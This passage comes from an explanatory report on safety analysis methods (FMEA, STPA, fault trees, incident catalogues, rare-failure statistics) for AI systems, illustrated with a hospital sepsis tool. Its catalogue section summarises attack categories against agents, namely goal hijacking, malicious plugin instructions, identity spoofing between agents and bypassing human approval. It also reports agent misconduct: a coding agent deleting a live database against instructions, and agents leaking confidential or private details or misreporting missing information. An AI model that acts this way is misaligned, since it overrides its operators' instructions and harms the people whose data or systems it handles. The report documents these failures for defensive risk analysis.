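This gives 100 of the 2,000 patients. The second factor must be conditional because a patient without a fever is hard for both the tool and the staff to recognise. If the staff miss 10% of all sepsis patients, multiplying 0.20 by 0.10 would predict 40 unnoticed cases, which is too few. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

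Fault trees can also supplement a worksheet. *Development and clinical implementation of a digital system for risk assessments* describes a radiotherapy department that had relied on FMEA alone for patient safety. After adding fault trees, its staff identified further checks that made treatment more robust.

The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles*, 2022), for hazards that arise without any fault. It covers functional insufficiencies, meaning that the specification is incomplete or the equipment doesn't perform well enough. For example, a working camera may fail to make out a pedestrian against a low sun. The low sun is a triggering condition, as the fever-suppressing drug is for the sepsis tool. Analysts look for triggering conditions related to sensors, planning algorithms, actuators and foreseeable misuse. The standard doesn't cover faults or cyberattacks.

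The standard sorts situations into four areas, which would look like this for the hospital:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: patients with a high fever, whom the tool flags reliably | Area 2: patients on the fever-suppressing drug |
| Unknown | Area 4: situations nobody has considered, which the tool handles well | Area 3: situations nobody has considered, which the tool handles badly |

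Discovering the drug problem moves it from Area 3 to Area 2. To protect patients, the hospital still has to improve the tool, restrict its use or leave these cases to human judgement, and then check that the change works. Area 3 is harder to manage because a team can't count the situations it hasn't thought of. ISO therefore requires a separate evaluation of the risk from unknown situations. The draft version, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), includes an annex on using STPA for automated vehicles, so a team can use the two methods together.

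### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Leveson and Thomas claim in their STPA handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases the analysts didn't know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified the cause. Such a blind comparison is the most persuasive kind of test, but Leveson developed the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving figures.

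Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. Three groups of seven each used all three methods, every time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The groups wrote down the software safety requirements they found. These are the average results:

| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types | Minutes |
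|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. The groups had a two-hour limit, and the STPA groups used nearly all of it. The claim that STPA takes much less effort doesn't hold, at least for beginners.

The first column adds up to 100%, which suggests that it measures each method's share of the combined lists, not the share of real hazards the method found. A group could therefore score well by listing many minor requirements. With only three lists per method, the experiment supports the view that STPA prompts people to write more, and more varied, requirements, but it can't show that the extra requirements would prevent accidents.

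Counts from hospitals are even harder to compare. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covered 62 studies, of which 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. One 2016 study applied both to stereotactic radiosurgery, a highly focused radiation treatment. FMEA gave 132 failure modes, while STPA gave 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios. The 472 scenarios can't be compared directly with the 132 failure modes, because one failure mode can have several causes.

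This kind of analysis can take considerable effort. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, analysed a highly automated system that redraws a patient's treatment plan during the session. A team of seven met for an hour a month for a year, and each member worked several hours between meetings. They examined 119 control actions and found 496 ways these could be unsafe. They judged that existing checks would catch 257 of them. The most common causes were accidental omission, rushing and poor training.

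Foote and colleagues conclude that most of the problems came from interactions between staff and software, and few from system failures. Their diagram partly explains this result, because it showed staff controlling the software. A diagram with the software as a controller might have given different proportions.

Finding a hazard also doesn't guarantee a good remedy. The team mostly chose trained staff and extra oversight, used automation least, and could not measure whether errors fell. In their review, Hindmarsh and colleagues similarly found that most remedies added work and few removed the source of the problem.

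A better comparison would check each method's predictions against later events. Foote and colleagues cite a clinic that did this with its FMEA after a year of treatments. Some of the original concerns had proved irrelevant, and the analysis had missed several failures that occurred. Until someone does the same for both methods on one system, the hospital has good reason to use FMEA for individual components and STPA for the interactions between them, but no good reason to assume that the two together find every hazard.

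### Applying STPA to AI systems

Researchers have extended STPA to cover how developers build a model as well as how people use it. *From Silos to Systems (2024)* presents a version called PHASE and finds it can detect sources of harm in both development and operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems (2023)* presents DeepSTPA, which adds control actions from the development process and divides the model's functions more finely. DeepSTPA identified more hazards, causes and remedies than ordinary STPA but took longer. The paper calls this unsurprising, since a diagram with more control actions gives analysts more questions to answer.

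The danger with AI agents often comes from a combination of tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can read a calendar, change events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, although reading a calendar and sending email are each harmless on their own.

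Doshi and colleagues started with the loss of privacy and used STPA to derive a requirement, then a rule that a separate program could enforce. The rule was that no private data may reach the email tool without the user's consent. They tested it in a mathematical model of the agent's possible actions. An automatic checker quickly found sequences that leaked data, but found none once the rule was added. The guarantee applies to the modelled tools and depends on private data being labelled correctly. The team had not yet built the program that would enforce the rule in a working agent.

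### Drafting the analysis with a language model

STPA takes so much work that several teams have tried using language models for part of it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

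The model then helped to shorten the long list by merging the hazards into 50, with a person deciding how finely to distinguish them. That is still at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend. Some, such as the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, are missing features that might contribute to a hazard. Hong and colleagues chose three items to pursue: poor personalisation, missing monitoring and the inability to withdraw consent. They did not choose recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which was also on the list. The exercise was an illustration and not a safety assessment, but it shows how much the analysis depends on the people who choose which hazards to pursue. It did not compare the model with human analysts, so the total time saved and the number of hazards missed remain unknown.

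Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe the typical errors in such drafts. Models cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their program creates a blank for each of the four ways each control action can be unsafe, and the model must fill in the blank or justify leaving it out. Automatic checks flag vague wording and unverified standards, and the program won't email a report with unresolved errors unless an engineer records a reason.

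Comparing drafts from several models is a less reliable check than it seems. An early version of the program reported total disagreement when two models had only given the same controller different names. Matching items by meaning instead of shared words raised measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. Even when models agree, the hazard may not be real, since two models can make the same mistake.

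Tetteh and colleagues also had the program analyse itself, to see whether it would rediscover the 29 principles that govern it. A strong pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair recovered 15. A scanner counted a principle as recovered if the text contained suitable wording, so these scores are weak evidence of the quality of the analysis. An earlier apparent jump to full coverage disappeared when the team repeated the test under fixed settings.

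People therefore need to verify every cited standard, check that each constraint is testable, and judge which hazards matter. They need to review suggested remedies just as carefully. Gutfraind and Bier used a language model to propose controls and found its raw output usually infeasible or too complex, though some of its ideas were interesting.

The most important check is for someone who works on the ward to compare the diagram with what happens there, and it needs to happen before the model fills in any blanks. Tetteh and colleagues' program covers every control action in the diagram, but the model also drafts the diagram. If the hospital's description doesn't mention that opening a record stops an alert, the model may fill in every blank and still miss the pharmacist's role.

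## Catalogues of known AI failures and what they leave out

A hospital listing the ways its AI system could fail can use catalogues that researchers and companies have published, checking which entries apply. What a catalogue contains depends heavily on how its compilers worked. Some interview experts and model threats, which means working out who might attack a system and where. Others rely on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, while others read logs of what AI agents did and label each failure, or collect public reports of incidents.

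### Microsoft's list for AI agents

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a list of failure modes for AI agents in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Bryan, Severi and colleagues present it as the result of a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of existing agents and ones they expected to see. Microsoft started from its red team's attacks on the company's own agents, had research and security groups across the company review the draft, and interviewed outside developers.

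The list has 27 failure modes. Security failures damage the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures typically harm users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents. Existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 modes, such as an organisation losing knowledge it used to have | 6 modes, such as impersonation of an agent |
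| Existing | 7 modes, such as misinterpreted instructions | 10 modes, such as incorrect permissions |

According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, this first version was largely forward-looking. A year of red-teaming against working agents then confirmed some of its predictions, falsified others and turned up failures that the team had not anticipated. The second version, from June 2026, adds seven categories:

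| New category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a plugin, carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | An attacker redirects the agent's aim while it still seems to be doing its task |
| Trust escalation between agents | An agent claims an identity or permission it doesn't have, and another agent believes it |
| Visual attack | Something on a screen looks harmless to people but misleads an agent that operates the screen |
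| Session contamination | Misleading information early in a long session distorts later steps |
| Protocol and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the standard connections between agents and tools |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals details of its own design that help an attacker |

The number of additions doesn't measure how much the 2025 analysis had missed, because some of them reflect clearer categories or later changes in technology. Microsoft split goal hijacking off from a broader category, agent compromise, because the 2025 analysis had not separated the two clearly enough. The entry on protocols covers technical standards that became common only after that analysis, and visual attacks became a practical concern when agents that operate screens moved from research into products.

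The prediction that attackers would get around human approval held up. Red-teamers exploited this failure more consistently than any other, partly because people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought. The hospital's program for blocking blood-test orders that no nurse has confirmed is little use if nurses confirm everything.

Microsoft doesn't name the falsified predictions in its announcement or mention removing any entry, so a team using the list can't tell which of the original failure modes the tests gave evidence against. People who compile these lists also have better grounds for adding entries than for deleting them, because a successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but testers may fail only because they missed a way in.

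Red-teaming also finds some kinds of failure more readily than others. All seven additions involve an attacker or make an attacker's work easier. Microsoft reports that testers saw a failure "at very high frequency", but those testers were skilled and chose their targets, so an ordinary ward might see the same failure often or never. Red-teaming also cannot detect slow failures. An organisation may take years to lose the knowledge that its agents have made unnecessary. No test of a few weeks would show this loss, but an experienced manager might foresee it in an interview, which is why the speculative part of the 2025 list is valuable.

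Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete. It also leaves out failures that an agent inherits from its underlying model, unless acting as an agent adds something new to them. The hospital, for example, couldn't use it to find that patients on the fever-suppressing drug get low risk scores. Microsoft recommends asking, for each category, whether that kind of failure can happen in one's own system, under what conditions, and which control would prevent or detect it. The answers can go straight into the FMEA worksheet.

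### Lists built from logs

An agent's log records its messages, tool calls and their results, so it can reveal failures that don't show in the final answer. A 2025 taxonomy of failures in teams of language-model agents is based on about 150 such logs. Its 14 failure modes fall into three categories: poor specification or design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

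Three people independently labelled 15 of the logs to see whether they would apply the definitions in the same way. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. The three annotators reached 0.88, which is high, though 15 logs is a small sample. This is evidence that the labels are clear, but not that the list is complete, because people can agree perfectly on how to sort failures into a list that lacks a whole category.

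The 2025 taxonomy dealt with agents that cooperate on behalf of a single client. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller, and can't see each other's files. They derived 20 failure modes in four categories from more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios. The categories cover finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and acting in the client's interest.

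Some of these failures make little sense when all the agents have the same client. In one dispute over a breached service contract, the two sides' agents filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had told the customer's agent confidential details about the cause of the breach. In another case, an agent preparing a legal document said that an expert's report was "not provided", but it had never contacted the agent that had the report.

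No agent in any of the runs went back to the original source to check another agent's factual claim. Suppose the hospital's laboratory belongs to an outside company with its own agent. If that agent wrongly replies that a patient has no lactate result, the sepsis tool might record the test as not done and carry on. A worksheet row for this failure needs a control outside both agents, such as an automatic comparison of the two organisations' records.

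Because people can't read thousands of logs in full, Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged theirs automatically and had people verify the most consequential tags. They concede that this process may have missed failures. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, several language models judging the same final responses against the same correct answers sometimes disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred. A high kappa among human annotators therefore doesn't show that a model doing their work is reliable.

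Researchers also can't tell from experiment logs how common a failure is in practice, because they choose the tasks. Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims only about which failures occur.

### Lists built from incidents

Incident reports concern real users, and often real harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases. Two of the researchers labelled the incidents and settled disagreements by discussion. They arrived at 14 failure modes in four categories, and one incident could count under several modes:

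| Category | Occurrences | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Use that the developer had not anticipated (6) |

The log-based taxonomy of 2025 also has 14 modes, but the two lists have little in common. Logs record what agents do during a task, while the incident reports mostly describe what people do with AI, such as committing fraud with faked videos. Most of the harm in those incidents fell on people who had not used the AI system themselves, and who would often not appear in a log of its run.

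A failure enters such a database only if somebody notices it and makes it public. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational subjects are overrepresented and point out that companies have little incentive to publicise problems they find during design and testing. The low count of release failures (nine) is therefore weak evidence that releases usually go well.

Slow harms rarely appear because both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. If the sepsis tool's detection rate fell gradually over a year, there would be no single event to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same gap for emotional dependence and subtle persuasion.

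Broader definitions let in reports that aren't discrete incidents. The OECD's incident monitor also accepts a "series of events", so a slow harm could qualify in principle. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that public databases also pick up articles about general patterns or possible vulnerabilities. It still treats their totals as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported.

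*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records about AI agents and autonomous machines, and separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations. In one record, which involved no attacker, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In 81 of the records, a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm, and 34 of those involved no attacker.

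Tests that consist only of attacks can miss failures that happen without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues examined one such benchmark, in which all 1,054 cases contained an attacker's instruction. An agent could pass every case and still delete a database on its own. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, but that gives them little reason to exaggerate failures that happen without an attacker.

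### Why incident counts don't give rates

The number of published incidents depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

Suppose databases gain 10 reports of sepsis tools missing cases in one year and 20 in the next. If hospitals used the tools on 1 million patients in the first year and 4 million in the second, reports fell from 10 to 5 per million patients. If the press also covered a larger share of failures in the second year, the failure rate fell by even more. Without the number of uses, nobody can tell whether the tools became more or less dangerous.

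Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where incident counts can be checked against better data, because companies testing them must report every collision and the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these official reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the media. The database gained at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

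Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of labels matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

Part of the mismatch may come from scope, since the database also includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas under human supervision. Even so, anyone relying on the media count would have learned almost nothing about the official one.

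The number of incidents in the database stayed flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents reflect more driving rather than worse safety. But the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with a constant rate.

Comparing groups within a catalogue can be just as misleading. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 8% of the 83 records about AI assistants involve real harm, compared with 54% of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. Much of this difference comes from how the cases became public, so it doesn't show that autonomy makes an agent about seven times as dangerous. Researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which seldom involve a victim, make up 76 of the assistant records but only 26 of the autonomous agent records. Kumar and colleagues therefore refuse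 to estimate failure rates from the registry.

An incident narrative is still good evidence that a failure can happen, and often of why it did. The deleted database is reason enough for the hospital to add a row for an agent that changes records after being told to stop. It also suggests withdrawing the agent's write permission as a control, instead of relying on the instruction. To rate how often the failure occurs, the hospital would need its own figures, such as how many orders its agent prepared and how many were wrong.

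### Do two teams list the same failures?

A team that has read every catalogue still has to decide which failures apply to its own process, and another team might decide differently. In 2009, two teams from the same English hospital trust separately ran an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They described the same main steps, from prescribing to monitoring, and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Their ratings also differed markedly, so they would have prioritised different problems.

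Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with the 22 relevant ward incidents in the trust's database from three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. A structured prompt might have helped, because the HAZOP guide word "no" and STPA's question about an action that is "not given" both lead directly to a missed dose.

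The teams' frequency estimates didn't match the database either. They expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Hospital staff don't report every incident, so this doesn't prove the teams wrong. The omitted doses are firmer evidence, since one report is enough to prove that a failure is possible.

A comparison of two teams on one process is too small to show how much FMEA lists usually overlap, but the few other healthcare studies of the question have also had unfavourable results. A hospital that runs one FMEA with one team should assume that a second team would add many failure modes to the list.

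### Estimating how many failure modes are missing

The overlap between two lists of failures can give a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose team A finds 50 failure modes in the hospital's sepsis system and team B finds 60, with 20 on both lists. Team B has found 20 of team A's 50, or 40%. If team B also found 40% of all the failure modes there are, its 60 are 40% of the total, which must be 150:

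estimated total = (A's modes × B's modes) / shared modes = (50 × 60) / 20 = 150

Together the teams have found 50 + 60 − 20 = 90 different modes, so about 60 remain unfound.

For the two antibiotic teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. The 83 they listed would be 56% of that total. That is close to the 59% of the 22 reported incidents that were of types on their lists, but the match is partly luck, because the first figure is a share of failure modes rather than incidents and 22 is a small sample.

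The estimate is sensitive to the number of shared modes. With 15 instead of 20, the hospital's total would be 200, and with 25 it would be 120. The teams therefore have to match entries by meaning. If they miss matches because the wording differs, as an early version of Tetteh and colleagues' program did, the estimate will be too high.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes team B is as likely to find a failure that team A missed as one that team A found. Some failures, such as a network outage, are obvious to everybody. Suppose 15 of the 20 shared modes are of this kind. Among the less obvious ones, team A found 35 and team B found 45, with only 5 in common. The formula gives 35 × 45 / 5 = 315 for these, and adding the 15 obvious ones brings the total to 330. The same two lists now give an estimate of 240 unfound modes instead of 60.

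Shared blind spots push the estimate down further. If nobody on either team knows that opening a patient's record stops the alert, that failure can't appear on either list, and the formula can't account for it. The estimate would be 150 whether there were 10 such failures or 200. Omitted doses were such a blind spot for both antibiotic teams, whose members came from the same trust and had similar training.

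The estimate can also be too high if the two teams have very different knowledge. A team of nurses and a team of software engineers, for example, might share few entries because they look for different kinds of failure. Two similar teams from one hospital are more likely to produce an underestimate, so it is safer to treat 60 as a rough minimum.

Catalogues can make this worse if the teams read them too early. Two teams that start from Microsoft's list will share many entries because they copied them from it. The hospital would do better to have the teams finish their own lists first and then check them against the catalogue. Any entry that applies to the hospital and that both teams missed is direct evidence of a blind spot.

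The same problem rules out using duplicates between incident databases to estimate the number of unrecorded incidents. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records, but they note that their sources overlap and are not random samples. A widely reported incident is likely to appear in several sources, while one that a company doesn't disclose may appear in none.

Even an accurate total would count every failure mode equally, whether it delays a report by a minute or leaves a patient without treatment. It also can't replace an estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case belongs to a kind never seen in the sample. The hospital's 60 unfound modes might together affect one patient in ten years or several every week.

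## Rare, severe failures

Tests mostly find failures that happen often. Suppose a fault in the sepsis tool attaches an alert to the wrong record for 1 patient in 10,000. A test on 1,000 patients has about a 10% chance of including at least one such case. The hospital sees 50,000 patients a year, so it would have about five cases annually.

Debugging also leaves the rare faults until last, because faults that often cause failures appear early and developers fix them first. Each later repair therefore brings a smaller gain in reliability. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a military-style command and control program. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the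 faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the hospital tests n patients and sees no failure of a certain kind. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

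n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, which still allows 50 events a year among 50,000 patients. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but this test isn't enough to show that. A tool that fails 40 times a year would pass the same test about 9% of the time. To bring the bound down to one event a year, the hospital would need 150,000 clean trials, three years' worth of patients. A single failure during the test would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

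The calculation assumes that the test patients resemble future ones and that each is a separate trial, so ten hourly readings from one patient do not count as ten trials. The calculation also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it misses half, the bound doubles, and 3,000 trials with no detected failures are consistent with up to 100 events a year.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean test implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a further period t will be free of failures, after a clean period t₀, is:

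t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3,000 patients without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be free of failures is therefore one half. The chance of a whole year without a failure is 3,000/53,000, or about 6%. Someone with good reasons to trust the design could be more optimistic, but Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence that any software development method justified strong confidence in advance.

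### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

The same arithmetic makes the most demanding safety targets impossible to verify by testing alone. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

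For cars, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They used the exact form of the rule of three, where C is the confidence level and R the probability of getting through a mile without a failure:

C = 1 − Rⁿ

With C at 95%, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Proving that a fleet is better takes much longer:

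| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row assumes that the fleet is 20% safer and gives the test an 80% chance of detecting it. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this and similar models for using a normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism matters little for the 11 billion miles, on which the safer fleet would cause about 99 deaths, but it matters a great deal if the fleet is much safer. If the true death rate were 80% lower, the same formula would give about 177 million miles. Human drivers would cause only about two deaths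 over that distance, and none one time in seven, so even a perfect record couldn't give 95% confidence. The 275 million miles don't depend on the bell curve and remain a minimum.

In 2016, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had reached 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes compared with the roughly 1,026 its human benchmark predicts. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or roughly 3 crashes instead of 58.

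Differences this large can't be due to chance, though they could partly reflect the choice of benchmark. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Together, these results are strong evidence that the taxis cause fewer injuries in the places where they operate.

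Waymo's figures don't show whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives the 2024 US rate as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. If a fleet had caused none over the same distance, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, only just below the human rate. With one death, the bound would be 1.75. Waymo's category of serious injury or worse combines deaths with injuries, so the number of deaths can't be determined from it.

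The national rate may also be the wrong comparison for city taxis. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, cite a study of a driverless fleet's expansion in San Francisco. The fleet first tested in areas where human drivers crashed less than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove mostly in areas where they crashed over 30% more, so a rate from the first period would have been a poor guide to the second. Federal crash reports don't help because they omit miles driven, and Scanlon and colleagues know of no company other than Waymo that has published such data for its deployed fleet.

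Software changes weaken the evidence further, because a repair can introduce a new fault. The 271 million miles were driven on a series of versions, so they are weaker evidence about the latest version than the same distance on that version alone. Most of these miles came from carrying passengers. They support continued use of the taxis, but Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could have collected them before release.

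### Why rare failures can be so severe

Many rare failures occur only under an unusual combination of ordinary conditions. If a bridge holds twice the expected weight, an engineer can infer that it will also hold the expected weight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because it fails on specific and often obscure combinations of events. If 20 conditions can each be present or absent, there are over a million combinations. Testing might cover each condition many times and still miss the dangerous combination.

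A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several parts or controls at once. If the hospital's automatic outage message travels over the same network as the laboratory results, one broken switch stops both. Multiplying the probability of an outage by the probability that the message fails would then greatly understate the risk.

Two controls can also fail together without sharing any equipment. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate teams wrote several versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than independent programs would. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose the hospital buys a second sepsis model that also misses 20% of cases. If the misses were independent, both models would miss 4% of the 2,000 patients, or 80. But the first model misses 90% of the 100 patients on the fever-suppressing drug and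 about 16% of the others. If the second has the same weakness, the expected number is:

(100 × 0.9²) + (1,900 × 0.163²) ≈ 81 + 51 = 132

This is 65% more than simple multiplication gives, even though the models' errors are independent within each group. The problem can be worse when the same model fills both roles. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so an agent that checks another's work may add little protection.

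Severity can be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for much of the total harm. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 failures each waste an hour of a nurse's time, while the thousandth does as much harm as 10,000 wasted hours. The average is then about 11 hours per failure. But a sample of 100 failures will miss the worst kind about nine times out of ten, and the average in those samples will be one hour. Pan and colleagues say that heavy-tailed severity is common among AI agents. They give no data for this, but the assumption is reasonable for any agent that can delete records or send orders.

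Rare failures happen regularly when a system is used widely enough. A failure that affects 1 patient in 100,000 would happen about once every two years in the hospital. If the supplier sells the tool to 200 hospitals of the same size, it would happen about 100 times a year. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. Wide use also creates a common cause of failure, since one faulty update can reach all 200 hospitals on the same day.

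### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but still hit the pedestrian before stopping. It then drove about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles an hour, with the pedestrian trapped underneath. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

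The engineering firm Exponent, which carried out the technical investigation, found that the software had lost track of the pedestrian's position and wrongly classified the event as a side collision with another vehicle. The software was designed to pull the car over after a side collision instead of keeping it where it was. A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify them as part of a person or keep tracking them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have been aware of some impact and would not have driven on without checking.

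Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor collisions, because a stationary car can cause another crash. It became dangerous here only because another car had thrown a person into the taxi's path, the software had misclassified the impact, and the person was under the taxi. One error also defeated two protections, because the choice of response and the check for people in the way both depended on knowing where the pedestrian was.

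In a recall notice the following month, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a million-mile test drive would have about a 1% to 10% chance of encountering one. A simulation with a person under a stopped car could have revealed the problem in a single run, but somebody first had to think of that situation. Analysts using STPA could identify it by asking when the action "pull over" would be unsafe.

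### Learning more from each test

Accelerated testing is meant to reveal more failures in the same amount of time. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds: running the system more often, giving it harder inputs, and making its surroundings worse, for example with bad weather or broken tools.

Running the system more often helps least. Butler and Finelli show that it can work even for extreme targets if the system normally receives few inputs and each test is quick. Their one-in-a-billion target takes over a million years to test at ten inputs a second, but about 16 months if the system normally receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. The sepsis tool could process years of past records in an afternoon, but the supply of distinct, well-diagnosed cases limits the test. The hospital needs a reliable diagnosis for every patient included, and running the same records again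 adds no new patients.

Stress tests with difficult inputs reveal more failures, but they don't measure how often the tool will fail on the ward. A bridge that can carry a heavy load can also carry a lighter one, whereas software can handle difficult inputs and still fail on easier ones. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress testing as more useful for debugging than for measuring reliability. The hospital might test the tool on records with missing temperatures, duplicate patients and results in the wrong units. Any failure would be a good reason to add a row to the worksheet, but passing would not prove that the tool handles ordinary records safely.

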